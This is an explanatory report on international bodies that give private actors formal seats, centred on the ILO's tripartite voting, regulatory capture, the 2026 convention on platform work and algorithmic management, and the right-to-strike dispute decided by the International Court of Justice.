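# International regimes that gave private actors formal seats, and their lessons for AI

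## What does a formal seat give a private actor, and what counts as capture?

International organisations are bodies that states set up by agreement to handle matters that cross borders, such as trade, disease or working conditions. Usually only states are members. Governments send the delegates, cast the votes and sign the treaties, and a company with a stake in the outcome has to try to influence them from outside. The set of rules, institutions and procedures by which states and others govern one issue across borders is called a regime. A few regimes give private actors a formal seat, meaning a place in the decision process that the written rules guarantee. Some of these seats come with a vote, while others carry little more than the right to attend and to speak when the chair allows it.

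The states-only default rests on an old doctrine, stated in Lassa Oppenheim's 1905 treatise, that international law is exclusively law between states, so nobody else can make it. *International Lobbying Law*, by the legal scholar Durkee, describes how the United Nations kept to that doctrine while giving outsiders a limited role. About 1,200 representatives of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) came to San Francisco for the signing of the UN Charter in 1945, and some pressed for official status. They got Article 71, which allows the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) to "make suitable arrangements for consultation" with such groups. It gave them no vote and no right to help draft treaties, and the Charter does not define "consultation".

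ECOSOC accredits only non-profit organisations, so individual companies are excluded, but trade associations qualify because they are non-profits, even though their members are companies. The World Coal Association can therefore apply for the same privileges as Amnesty International, which are to send observers to meetings, submit papers and talk to delegates in the corridors. Durkee's *Industry Lobbying and "Interest Blind" Access Norms at International Organizations* found that 462 of roughly 4,600 accredited organisations listed business and industry among their fields in January 2017. That is probably an undercount, since the organisations describe themselves and nobody checks the descriptions closely.

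A firm can also seek influence without accreditation, by persuading its own government, whose delegates do vote, or by working through front groups that pass for grassroots organisations. *Astroturf Activism* (Durkee 2017) documents the use of such front groups at the international level. No general law governs international lobbying. *How International Organizations Regulate Lobbyist Access* (Durkee 2026) finds that organisations are moving in opposite directions. The World Health Organization (WHO) has tightened its rules, while newer bodies such as the vaccine alliance GAVI let outside groups participate directly.

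### From consultation to veto

Ranked by what the rules allow, the possible roles run as follows.

1. Consultation. The organisation asks outsiders for their views and may ignore the answers. The International Monetary Fund does this through open calls for comment that run for six to eight weeks.
2. Observer status. The holder may attend, speak and submit papers, but has no vote and cannot formally block a decision. (What ECOSOC calls consultation is, in these terms, observer status.)
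3. A place on a national delegation. A government takes an industry employee along as an adviser. The adviser hears the private discussions and may help write the country's position, but the vote belongs to the state, and the government can take somebody else next time.
4. A seat on a working group. The holder helps write the draft that others will later adopt.
5. A vote. The holder's yes or no counts towards the result, and the holder can lose.
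6. A veto. Nothing passes without the holder's agreement. Under a consensus rule, where a decision fails if any full participant formally objects, every full participant has one.

This ranking is of formal power, which can be a poor guide to influence. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts treaties and model laws on commercial matters such as insolvency and arbitration. Its members are states that the UN General Assembly elects for six-year terms, and professional and trade bodies attend as observers. UNCITRAL decides by "consensus", which it takes to mean a substantially prevailing view, so no single state can veto a text. Observers may speak at any point and circulate their own papers, and the chair hears them along with everyone else when judging which view prevails. In 2007 France complained that it had become hard to tell members from observers, and Durkee reports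 that the secretariat readily admitted this. An observer at UNCITRAL may well have more influence than a voter in a body where the large states settle matters beforehand.

In *Private Sector Participants in International Rulemaking*, Durkee suspects that the arrangements in the middle, which are the most common, are also the worst. Durkee expects two models to last: deep engagement with a few chosen participants, or open public comment at arm's length. The reason is that rules separating commercial from non-commercial applicants tend to break down, because companies have ties to other kinds of groups that outsiders often cannot see. This is a hypothesis about design that needs to be tested against the record of actual regimes.

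### Two meanings of "binding"

UNCITRAL is open partly because much of what it produces binds nobody. But people arguing about companies in international bodies often switch between two meanings of "binding". A firm's role may be binding, meaning that its vote or consent has legal effect on the decision, or the decision may bind the firm, which then has a legal duty to comply.

Whether a private actor has a vote in an international body is separate from whether it must follow the body's decisions. Suppose a hypothetical international board for lift safety issues only recommendations. Alto, a manufacturer with a vote on the board, opposes a new brake standard and loses, but can lawfully go on selling its old brakes. Borea, a smaller rival in another country, has no seat and was not consulted on the standard. It must nevertheless redesign its whole range to comply, because its government writes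 all the board's recommendations into national law.

A seat for "industry" can benefit some firms at the expense of others. Makers of generic medicines, which are copies of existing drugs, have been in something like Borea's position. Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* describes the International Conference on Harmonization, in which drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan wrote standards for approving new medicines together with the associations of companies that hold the patents. Regulators then applied the same standards to generics. The generic makers had no seat when the standards were written, and they bore costs that, according to Berman, experts regard as scientifically unjustified. A later reform gave them some rights to participate, though not equal ones.

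Both meanings can apply at once. A firm that helps write a rule it must then obey brings useful knowledge to the drafting, but it also has a strong incentive to keep the rule mild.

### Influence and capture

A formal seat may lead to capture, in which a regulated industry steers rules or enforcement away from the regulating body's public purpose and towards its own interests. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler also proposed inferring a policy's purpose from who gains by it.

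Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think it is far too easy to find capture by looking for who gains from a rule, because any regulation moves money around and so creates some winners. One of their examples is the American limits on cotton dust in factories. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi read this as a sign that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. They may have, but inertia, broad public support for the rule, or a political system in which any policy is hard to change would also explain why they stopped asking.

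Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone alleging capture to do three things. The first is to define the public interest specifically enough for evidence to prove the definition wrong. The second is to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is to show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

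Intent alone is not enough to show capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will be inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one interested party expected, not what the commission did.

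The tobacco industry's campaign against the WHO is much better evidence of intent. Drawing on an inquiry that the WHO commissioned, Durkee recounts how the wider tobacco industry took control of an association of tobacco growers and used it as a front to undermine the WHO's work on tobacco control. The industry did not need a vote to do this, and the WHO now refuses to deal with it at all. Excluding companies from the formal process evidently does not stop them from trying to steer it.

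Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. They also distinguish the capture Stigler worried about, in which established firms use rules to keep competitors out, from what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get the rules weakened or keep them from being applied.

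Berman uses "capture" more loosely. "Information capture" occurs when regulators depend on industry for information, and "representational capture" when they hear mostly from industry. Both are usually legal. By the stricter standard, these conditions make capture likely but are not capture themselves, because officials who hear mostly from one side may drift towards it without anyone planning it. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the strict standard will miss some real cases, because intent is hard to document.

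The public interest is even harder to define. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket, an online magazine on economics and politics, measuring it by the statutes a legislature has passed. The nearest international equivalent is a regime's founding text. That text is a usable standard, but if an industry shaped it, the body can follow it faithfully and still serve the industry.

Because direct proof of intent is rare, a comparison of regimes has to rely on evidence in the public record. Four tests are practical.

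Companies will find it harder to steer a body that includes a countervailing group, an organised participant with opposed interests and enough rights and resources to check them. Formal equality is not enough if only one side can afford to send people to every meeting.

Judging whether outcomes moved towards industry requires comparing them with the regime's stated purpose over some length of time, because a single decision that favours industry may simply have been a good one.

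Did industry lose decisions it cared about? This is probably the most telling of the four questions, because an industry can win for many innocent reasons. Defeats are evidence against capture, but a shortage of defeats may only mean that firms kept proposals that threatened them off the agenda.

One test for capture is whether anyone enforced the rules against firms. Corrosive capture would look like a strict rule that nobody applies, which a reader could not detect from the rulebook alone.

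### The four regimes

Four regimes that gave private actors formal seats have records long enough for these tests. Two of them give companies a vote, although a common impression is that all four do. That impression is easiest to understand for Codex, the food standards body. Some scholars have hailed it as an innovator because so many trade associations attend, but Durkee shows that its access rules are the ordinary UN kind. A private actor can also have a vote without being a member. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, the members are states, and the employers' delegate is one of four people representing a country, although Durkee describes business and unions as having full membership.

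The peace treaty that ended the First World War created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to set international labour standards. Each member state sends two delegates for its government, one for its employers and one for its workers, and each delegate votes separately.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California non-profit that has coordinated the internet's system of names and addresses since 1998. The companies that run and sell domain names have votes on the council that manages policy for generic names, such as those ending in .com, and their contracts require them to follow the resulting policies.

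The UN's food and health agencies established the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1962 to write international food standards. Only states are members, and industry associations take part as observers on the same terms as consumer groups.

The Kimberley Process has run a certification scheme since 2003 to keep conflict diamonds out of legal trade. These are rough stones that rebel movements sell to pay for wars against governments. Governments make the decisions, while the diamond industry and civil society groups hold observer seats and take part in the working groups.

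## How do employers and unions vote on labour treaties at the ILO?

Of the four regimes, only the ILO lets private actors vote on the text of treaties. Employers' and workers' representatives also take part in everything else the organisation does, including supervising treaties already in force (La Hovary 2015). This system, in which governments, employers and workers all share in decisions and vote, is called tripartism.

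A commission of the Paris Peace Conference, chaired by the American union leader Samuel Gompers, designed the ILO in 35 meetings in February and March 1919. Fear of revolution hurried the work. Radicals were trying to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria at the time, and the founders hoped that labour reform would head off such movements, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. There was also an economic reason. George Barnes, the British delegate who presented the plan, told the peace conference that countries had sometimes put off improving working conditions because they feared competition from places with lower wages. Barnes also said he had once had more faith in penalties, according to the minutes in the US State Department's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919*. But states would not take orders from an authority above them,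 so the plan relied on publicity and goodwill. Since the ILO could not compel anyone, it had good reason to include employers and workers.

The commission's report, printed with those minutes, explains the votes. The commission felt strongly that each delegate should vote individually and not as part of a national bloc, because employers and workers would trust the new conference only if their delegates could speak freely. It split over how many votes each group should have. The French, American, Italian and Cuban delegations wanted governments, employers and workers to have equal voting power. They argued that workers would never accept a conference in which governments and employers together outnumbered them three to one. The British, Belgian and other delegations wanted each government to have two votes, because national legislatures would have to approve the treaties the conference drafted,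 and there was little point in adopting texts that governments would refuse.

The British side also predicted that governments would side with the workers more often than against them, in which case the second government vote would help the workers. With equal thirds, a two-thirds majority would be "practically impossible" whenever the employers voted together against a text. The commission chose the British plan by a narrow majority. The equal-thirds plan, which its supporters meant to reassure the workers, would have given employers something close to a veto.

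*International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization* describes many trade unionists' open disappointment with the ILO, which unions could at best use to pursue their demands. The international union federation nevertheless soon adapted, and built more and more of its international work around lobbying at the ILO.

### Who sits and who votes

Under the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), each country sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, which meets at least once a year. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers, which is still the ratio set in 1919. An employers' delegate can vote against their own government and with employers from other countries.

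Governments formally nominate all four delegates, but they must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the organisations "most representative" of each side in the country, if such organisations exist. This limits their ability to pick people who will side with them. The Conference checks the delegates' credentials and can refuse, by two thirds of the votes cast, to admit anyone it considers improperly nominated.

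Another rule protects the balance between employers and workers. If a government nominates only one of its two non-government delegates, or the Conference rejects one of them, the remaining delegate may speak but not vote. A government therefore cannot strengthen the employers by leaving the workers' seat empty, because its employer delegate would lose their vote. By default, the Constitution also requires each state to pay the travel and subsistence of its whole delegation. This helps make the unions a real countervailing group, since they don't have to pay for the trip to Geneva, although it does not cover research or staff at home.

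A 56-member Governing Body runs the organisation between conferences. Governments hold 28 seats, employers 14 and workers 14, all for three-year terms. Ten of the government seats go to the states "of chief industrial importance", and the government delegates choose the states that fill the other 18. The employers' delegates at the Conference elect the 14 employer members, and the workers' delegates elect theirs, so governments have no say over who fills these seats.

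The employers' delegate speaks for a national federation, and no company has a seat of its own. The federation's members may include businesses as different as banks and bakeries, so a shipping line or delivery-app company that wants something from the ILO first has to persuade other employers.

### From proposal to national law

A labour treaty, which the ILO calls a convention, starts as an item on the Conference agenda. The Governing Body sets that agenda after considering suggestions from governments and representative organisations of employers and workers. A government may object to an item, but the Conference can keep it by a two-thirds vote. The Conference can also add a new subject to the next year's agenda by the same majority, so the Governing Body cannot permanently block a widely supported subject.

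The ILO's permanent staff, the International Labour Office, prepares reports on the subject, and a committee of the Conference normally negotiates the text. The Conference then decides whether the text should be a convention, which states can ratify, or a recommendation, which only offers guidance. Adopting either requires two thirds of the votes cast.

Adopting a treaty does not bind member states to its contents, but it does oblige all of them, including those that voted against it, to put the text before their parliament or other competent authority within a year, or 18 months in exceptional circumstances. This duty is what remains of much stronger proposals. In 1919 the French and Italian delegations wanted states to ratify even if their legislatures disagreed, with a right of appeal to the League of Nations. The original British draft required ratification unless the legislature objected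 within a year. The Americans replied that their federal government could not make promises for 48 states that held most of the power over labour law. Today, if the competent authority rejects the treaty, the government only has to report from time to time on its law and practice.

A convention binds the states that ratify it, and it affects firms only through the laws those states pass. An employers' delegate therefore casts a vote with legal effect, but the convention may change nothing for the delegate's members if their country never ratifies it.

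Ratification is very uneven. *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, written by Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker around the organisation's centenary, reports that the eight conventions the ILO calls fundamental had over 91 per cent of all possible ratifications. The Domestic Workers Convention of 2011 had 25 ratifications. The paper also found that the ILO was turning to softer instruments. Since 1998 it had adopted nine conventions and protocols but 17 recommendations, and more than half of the recommendations stood alone instead of filling in the details of a convention.

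States that ratify a convention must report every year on what they have done and send copies to the employers' and workers' organisations at home, which are well placed to spot exaggerations. These organisations can also file a "representation" alleging that a state is not observing a convention. The Governing Body may ask the government for an explanation and, if it finds the answer unsatisfactory, publish the exchange. Another state that has ratified the same convention, or any delegate to the Conference, can file a complaint, which is more serious. The Governing Body may then appoint a Commission of Inquiry. A government that rejects the commission's findings can take the matter to the International Court of Justice. If it ignores them, the Governing Body may recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient".

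Jakovleski and colleagues describe how this worked for Qatar, which faced a complaint over forced labour and labour inspection. After three years the ILO process ended with the complaint withdrawn and the government committed to a three-year programme of technical cooperation. All of it concerned the conduct of a state. No employer in Qatar had to answer to the ILO. (How far the supervisors may go in interpreting a convention became the subject of the employers' dispute over the right to strike.)

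### What it takes to block a convention

Employers hold 25 per cent of the votes at the Conference, and governments hold 50 per cent. Blocking a convention takes more than a third of the votes, so a united employers' group needs about 8.3 percentage points more. If all the workers vote in favour, those votes must come from slightly more than a sixth of the governments.

If 180 countries send full delegations and everybody votes, there are 720 votes, of which 480 are needed to adopt a convention and 241 to block it. The employers have 180 votes, so they need 61 more to block a convention. Each government has two votes, so 31 governments are enough. Under the equal-thirds plan of 1919, there would have been 540 votes and a threshold of 360, exactly the combined total of governments and workers. If all the employers voted against a convention, a single government or worker delegate joining them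 would have blocked it.

The same figures apply to the workers' group. They also mean that even if employers and workers agree, they need the support of a third of the governments to pass a treaty, and that governments cannot pass one by themselves.

In practice, many delegates abstain or are absent. The two-thirds rule counts only votes cast, so an abstention does not count as a "no". Enough abstentions can still defeat a text, because the ILO Constitution makes a vote void unless the votes cast amount to at least half the number of delegates attending the Conference.

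A convention on working conditions in fishing failed on 16 June 2005 because the vote, 288 in favour and 8 against, fell one short of the quorum of 297. Mathew reports in *A Lost Opportunity* that the employers' delegates abstained, together with many Asian governments and those of Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. Mathew worked for the International Collective in Support of Fishworkers, which wanted the convention, and believes that its opponents arranged the abstentions to void the vote. But Mathew was puzzled that some of the governments abstained, since they had taken part enthusiastically in the committee and had got what they argued for. The committee had agreed the text without a vote.

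Brightmine's *International*, a news report for personnel managers, instead attributes the defeat to the two-thirds rule, reporting 139 abstentions and a requirement of 290 votes. But 290 is two thirds of 435, which is the number of votes cast plus the abstentions. The rule excludes abstentions, so the 288 votes in favour were 97 per cent of the 296 cast. The figures for the second attempt in 2007, in ICSF's *Fishing Convention*, fit Mathew's account. They give a two-thirds threshold of 293, which is correct for the 439 votes cast, excluding 22 abstentions.

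If just one of the 139 delegates who abstained in 2005 had voted against the convention, the vote would have met the quorum and the convention would have passed by 288 to 9. It would have passed with anywhere between 1 and 136 of them voting against it, and would have failed under the two-thirds rule only if at least 137 had done so. To defeat a popular text, therefore, nearly all of its opponents have to abstain or nearly all have to vote against it.

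Absences make a quorum harder to reach, just as abstentions do. A quorum of 297 implies about 594 delegates at the Conference, and only 435 voted or abstained, so nearly 160 did neither. In the example above, with all 720 delegates present, 180 employers could abstain and still leave 540 votes, far above the quorum of 360. To void that vote, they would need more than half the governments to abstain too. Abstaining is therefore the easier way to block a treaty only when many delegates are already absent.

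The employers' boycott only delayed the convention. The Conference voted again two years later and adopted it by 437 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions, far too few for the employers to have repeated their boycott. The delay was worth something to fleet owners facing new costs, but much less than a veto.

### The shipowners' veto

Merchant shipping has its own labour treaty, the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which brings together the rules on seafarers' working and living conditions. Governments, shipowners and seafarers negotiated it by consensus, holding a preparatory conference in 2004 and another meeting in 2005 to settle the remaining issues (Harrison 2008). The International Labour Conference adopted it by 314 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. More than 100 states have since ratified it.

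The detailed rules of the Maritime Labour Convention are in a part called the Code, which the parties can amend by a special procedure. Amendments go first to a Special Tripartite Committee, made up of two representatives of each government that has ratified the convention, plus shipowners and seafarers appointed by the Governing Body. According to an ILO report, one meeting drew 158 government representatives, 15 shipowners and 15 seafarers, so on a simple headcount the shipowners would have had 8 per cent of the votes.

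The convention corrects this by weighting votes. Under Article XIII, shipowners and seafarers each have half the voting power of the governments present and entitled to vote, which restores the familiar split of 50 per cent for governments and 25 per cent for each of the other two groups. South Africa has incorporated the treaty into its shipping law, and the article's text appears in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951 (Act No. 57 of 1951)*.

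Article XV, whose text is on the legal database i-law, turns the shipowners' quarter of the vote into a veto. At least half of the ratifying governments must have representatives at the meeting, and two thirds of the committee must vote in favour. That majority must include at least half of the government voting power, half of the shipowners' and half of the seafarers'. With 15 shipowners of equal weight, at least eight must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The shipowners or the seafarers can therefore block a proposal on their own, whereas employers at the Conference need allies among governments.

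So far the treaty has not gone out of date, although the shipping industry can block changes to it. Lo Piccolo's *What is the Special Tripartite Committee* recounts that the committee's first meeting, in April 2014, dealt with crew claims and with seafarers abandoned by their employers, and that its proposals went on to the Conference for approval. Under Article XV, those proposals needed the support of at least half the shipowners' voting power. Abandoned crews embarrass respectable owners, but abandoning a crew saves less scrupulous owners money.

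Two years later the committee agreed to the shipowners' request to match the rules for renewing a ship's labour certificate to those in other maritime treaties. The shipowners wanted the change because a late certificate could cause trouble with inspectors in foreign ports. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS 2016), which coordinates maritime employers at the ILO, welcomed the result.

The certificate episode suggests why the veto has done less harm than it might have. Ships move between jurisdictions and face inspection in each, so owners who already comply have a commercial interest in a single up-to-date rulebook that also binds their cheaper rivals. Employers in an industry without such inspections might use the same veto far more freely. The list of adopted amendments also omits any ideas that seafarers never proposed because they expected the shipowners to refuse.

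### Automated management and the 2026 convention

The most recent test of the ordinary voting rules was a treaty on work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. The Governing Body put the subject on the Conference agenda in 2023, and negotiations followed in 2025 and 2026. Platforms commonly use automated systems to assign jobs, set pay, rate workers and shut down workers' accounts, and unions wanted the treaty to cover these systems.

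The employers' group wanted the convention to leave out management by software, according to Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026). The group argued that "regulating technology" was outside the ILO's mandate and warned that it would harm innovation and intrude on companies' operations and commercial secrets. The United States and some other governments supported the group. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation based in Latin America, finds the mandate argument hard to accept. When a human supervisor assigns tasks and suspends people, everyone recognises this as management and applies labour law to it. It is not obvious why the same decisions should be treated as a product feature when software makes them.

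The employers lost on that point. On 12 June 2026 the Conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Its definition of a platform includes automated decision-making, according to the legal analysis *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026). Under the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or help make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation and a review, with appropriate human involvement, when such a system seriously harms them, for example by withholding pay or deactivating an account.

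The vote totals allow an estimate of how the employers' delegates voted. Human Rights Watch and Derechos Digitales between them name two governments that voted against the treaty, the United States and New Zealand, and eight that abstained. If each of these governments used both its votes, they account for 4 of the 8 votes against and 16 of the 36 abstentions. That leaves at most 24 employer delegates who could have voted against or abstained. The others either supported the treaty or did not take part, and the events of 2005 were not repeated.

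Employers had won enough to make the convention tolerable. It requires states to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information" but doesn't define the term, and Derechos Digitales fears that companies will use the clause to keep their algorithms secret. Much of the rest depends on national law. The Trinidad Tribune reported that Roberto Suarez Santos, who heads the International Organisation of Employers, praised the treaty for letting countries decide by their own criteria who counts as an employee.

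Some of the more demanding provisions never reached a vote. In May a group of civil society organisations complained, in Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026), that successive drafts had removed several of the convention's provisions, merged them, or moved them into the accompanying recommendation. The Conference then ran out of time to finish the recommendation. It was non-binding, but the provisions that negotiators had moved there now appear in no adopted text.

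Platforms have no new obligations under the treaty yet. The employment law firm Littler, in *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, considers ratification unlikely in the United States, whose government opposed the treaty throughout, and more likely in many European countries. An American company with drivers in both places could have to explain its algorithm's decisions in Europe but not in the United States.

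AI also came up in the same Conference's discussion on gender equality, where the global union federation IndustriALL reports that employers wanted to confine the question of biased AI systems to the platform talks. In those talks, however, employers were arguing that technology was not the ILO's business. The workers' delegates kept language on biased algorithms in the gender text. They also obtained a commitment to hold a meeting of experts on AI and social dialogue, the ILO's term for negotiation and consultation between governments, employers and workers. A meeting of experts is far less than a convention, but it gives employers and workers an early say in what the ILO should do next.

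### Those without a seat

Tripartism relies on employers' federations and unions to represent everyone in the world of work, but they leave out many people. Street vendors, home-based workers and the owners of very small businesses often belong to neither. The Constitution requires only the "most representative" organisations. This is a relative test, so a union federation can meet it while representing a small minority of its country's workforce.

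The fishing convention shows how this can distort a debate. The employers' spokesperson, Rose Karikari Anang, came from Ghana's industrial fleet. She told the Conference that the text was too rigid for developing countries, where most fishers work on a small scale. Two days before the vote, representatives of small-scale fishers from Chile, India and Senegal had said at a panel in Geneva that they wanted the convention. Unlike Anang's group, they could not vote. Mathew, who was not neutral, accused the owners of large vessels of using small ones as an excuse for their objections.

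Excluded workers made a similar complaint about the platform talks. WIEGO, a network that supports workers in informal employment, took up their slogan, "Nothing for Us, Without Us", in *No worker left behind* (2026). It called on platforms to cover the costs of fuel, data and tools and to pay for waiting time. The adopted treaty guarantees a minimum wage and compensation for work expenses to workers in an employment relationship. For independent workers, who are the least likely to have a union at the talks, governments need only consider whether a minimum wage should apply.

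The ILO has responded mainly by widening the reach of its standards. In 2015 the Conference adopted, almost unanimously, a recommendation on moving workers and businesses from the informal to the formal economy, which the ILO expected to help fill a "major gap" in its standards. The 2026 convention also covers informal platform workers, and it gives all platform workers some rights, such as freedom of association and a safe workplace, whatever their legal status. These measures do address the charge that the ILO neglects such workers, but they don't give them a vote.

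The case for keeping the membership narrow is that unions and employers' federations have members who can replace their leaders, and they can often deliver on a bargain at home. A campaign group that claims to speak for street vendors may lack both qualities. But Jakovleski and colleagues argue that unions and employers also have every incentive to preserve a structure that favours them, and that new practices have therefore grown up around the formal rules without changing them. Adding a fourth group of voting delegates would require an amendment to the Constitution, which needs two thirds of the votes at the Conference and then ratification by member states. Employers and workers hold half of the Conference votes, so together they can block an amendment.

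## What happened when ILO employers disputed the right to strike?

Employers at the ILO rarely have the votes to stop a new convention, but they had more success in stalling the supervision of an old one, Convention No. 87 of 1948, on freedom of association and the right to organise. It binds the 158 states that have ratified it, which do not include the United States, China, India or Brazil, according to Littler Mendelson's *International Court of Justice Recognizes the Right to Strike*. The word "strike" does not appear in the convention, and employers and unions argued for more than three decades over whether it protects a right to strike. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said that it does.

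### Two levels of supervision

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains that two permanent committees check whether states keep to the conventions they have ratified.

The Committee of Experts has 20 members, whom the Governing Body appoints as individuals. They review government reports and any submissions from unions and employers' associations. When they find a serious problem, they publish an "observation" about the country. They also write a General Survey, which compares law and practice across ILO member states.

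The experts' findings then go to the Committee on the Application of Standards, which meets during the annual Conference and consists of government, employer and worker delegates. This standards committee draws up a list of cases from the experts' observations, debates them and reports to the full Conference. If a country bans strikes by bank clerks, the experts can criticise the ban in writing, but the government will face a debate in Geneva only if the standards committee lists the case. In practice the employers' and workers' groups have to agree on the list, so either group can hold it up.

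### How the dispute grew

The ILO's supervisors gradually came to treat the right to strike as protected by Convention 87. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association, which handles complaints about union rights, considered a case about Jamaica, then a British colony. It called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, but did not say that the convention protected it. In 1959 the experts wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1992 they were sure that the right of unions to organise their activities "includes recourse to strikes". By then the Committee on Freedom of Association had also linked strikes to the convention. A third of its 18 members come from the employers' side of the Governing Body, although they serve as individuals and do not bind their group.

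From 1989 the employers' delegates on the standards committee disputed both this reading and the experts' authority to interpret the convention. The committee kept working until 2012, when the experts published a General Survey that covered Convention 87 and strikes. The employers called the experts' comments "illegitimate" and would not discuss any case that involved the convention or a right to strike. The employers' and workers' groups could not agree on a list of cases, so the committee examined none that year. Governments that the experts had criticised over forced labour or child labour also avoided debate.

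The workers could have saved the 2012 session by accepting a list without strike cases, but that would have given the employers what they wanted. In later years the committee took up cases under Convention 87 but left the right to strike out of its conclusions. In 2013 the employers also asked for the experts' reports to include a caveat that no tripartite body had approved the experts' views and that those views were not binding.

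The employers' blockade affected only the upper level of the supervisory system. The experts kept writing to governments about strikes, and Kiribati told them in 2022 that it had amended its strike law. In 2023, a Commission of Inquiry on Myanmar found that the convention protects the right to strike. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* finds no indication that other courts, such as the European Court of Human Rights, lost confidence in the ILO's committees after 2012.

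### The vote to go to court

Article 37 of the ILO Constitution says that disputes over the meaning of a convention "shall be referred for decision" to the ICJ. The ILO had not referred this dispute because too few governments wanted to. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts that in 2015, without a clear majority for a referral, employers and workers settled on a joint declaration that left the legal question open. The governments on the Governing Body said that year that freedom of association could not be fully realised without a right to strike, but they did not say that Convention 87 contained one.

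In July 2023 the workers' group formally asked for a referral. The Geneva Observer's *Showdown between Workers and Employers at the ILO* reported that 36 governments backed the request and that employers were accusing the ILO of partiality. The Governing Body voted for the referral on 10 November 2023.

The employers wanted the International Labour Conference to negotiate a new standard on strikes instead. The International Organisation of Employers' statement *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* complains of a "forced vote" and argues that the Conference's 748 delegates should decide the scope and limits of the right. This argument has some merit, because someone has to settle those details and a court is badly placed to do it.

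But the choice of forum also affected how easily each group could block a decision. On the Governing Body, where the workers supported the referral, the employers needed half of the governments to defeat it. At the Conference, a new standard needs two thirds of the votes, so either the employers or the workers could have blocked any text with the help of little more than a sixth of the governments. Unless the two groups had reached a compromise, which they had failed to do since 1989, the employers' route would have led back to the existing deadlock, in which the standards committee said nothing about strikes.

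The employers' objection was also hard to reconcile with their argument in 2013, when they told the Conference that the experts could not interpret conventions because the Constitution gave that job to the ICJ.

### The case against a right to strike in Convention 87

UN News (2025) reported that at the hearings in October 2025, Roberto Suárez Santos of the IOE told the judges that employers did not object to the right to strike in principle, but that Convention 87 did not cover it, explicitly or implicitly. He argued that reading the right into the convention would impose detailed rules on national labour systems that had each reached their own balance.

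The employers' best evidence was the drafting history. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed asking how far countries recognised and protected the right to strike. The UN resolution that passed the subject to the ILO did not mention strikes. The ILO's staff then consulted governments and reported in 1948 that several had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the convention concerned only freedom of association and not the right to strike. Strikes would come up under a separate agenda item on conciliation and arbitration. The staff therefore left strikes out of the draft.

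Some participants in the case argued that such records deserve more weight at the ILO than elsewhere, because they show what governments, employers and workers agreed. On this view, a state that ratified Convention 87 accepted that agreement, and a panel of legal experts could not expand it afterwards. The employers added that the experts' terms of reference did not mention interpretation and that member states had never formally approved the experts' reading.

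### The case for it

The workers based their argument on the purpose of unions. Article 3 of the convention gives workers' and employers' organisations the right to organise their activities and formulate their programmes, and Article 10 defines them as bodies for "furthering and defending" their members' interests. A union that can never call a strike has little to bargain with. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) argued that a treaty should be read so that its guarantees have practical effect. The title of Novitz and Hendy's (2026) commentary, *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, makes the same point more bluntly.

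Practice also supported the workers' position. Like the two standing committees, five Commissions of Inquiry since 1971, on Greece, Poland, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe and Myanmar, had read the convention as protecting the right to strike. States had decades to object, and most of those bound by the convention accepted this reading.

### How the Court reached its answer

All 14 judges agreed to take the case. One participant had urged them to decline, arguing that an answer would decide a dispute between employers and workers without both sides' consent and would endanger dialogue at the ILO. The judges replied that the ILO had tried to settle the matter internally and that its Constitution did not require it to exhaust other procedures first. Courts of this kind normally hear from states and international organisations, but the judges also invited submissions from six private bodies with consultative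 status at the ILO, including the IOE and the ITUC.

The judges then chose a method of interpretation, which did much to decide the outcome. Under the general rules of treaty interpretation, a court looks first at the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and treats drafting records as secondary. The judges saw no special ILO rule that gave these records more weight, so the records, which were the employers' best evidence, could only confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity.

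The judges reasoned that "activities" is a broad word that can include strikes. The convention contains two express limits: organisations must respect the law of the land, and states may decide how far the guarantees apply to the armed forces and police. Neither limit excludes strikes. Protecting strikes also fits the convention's aim of improving working conditions through freedom of association, because strikes are one of the main tools workers use for that purpose.

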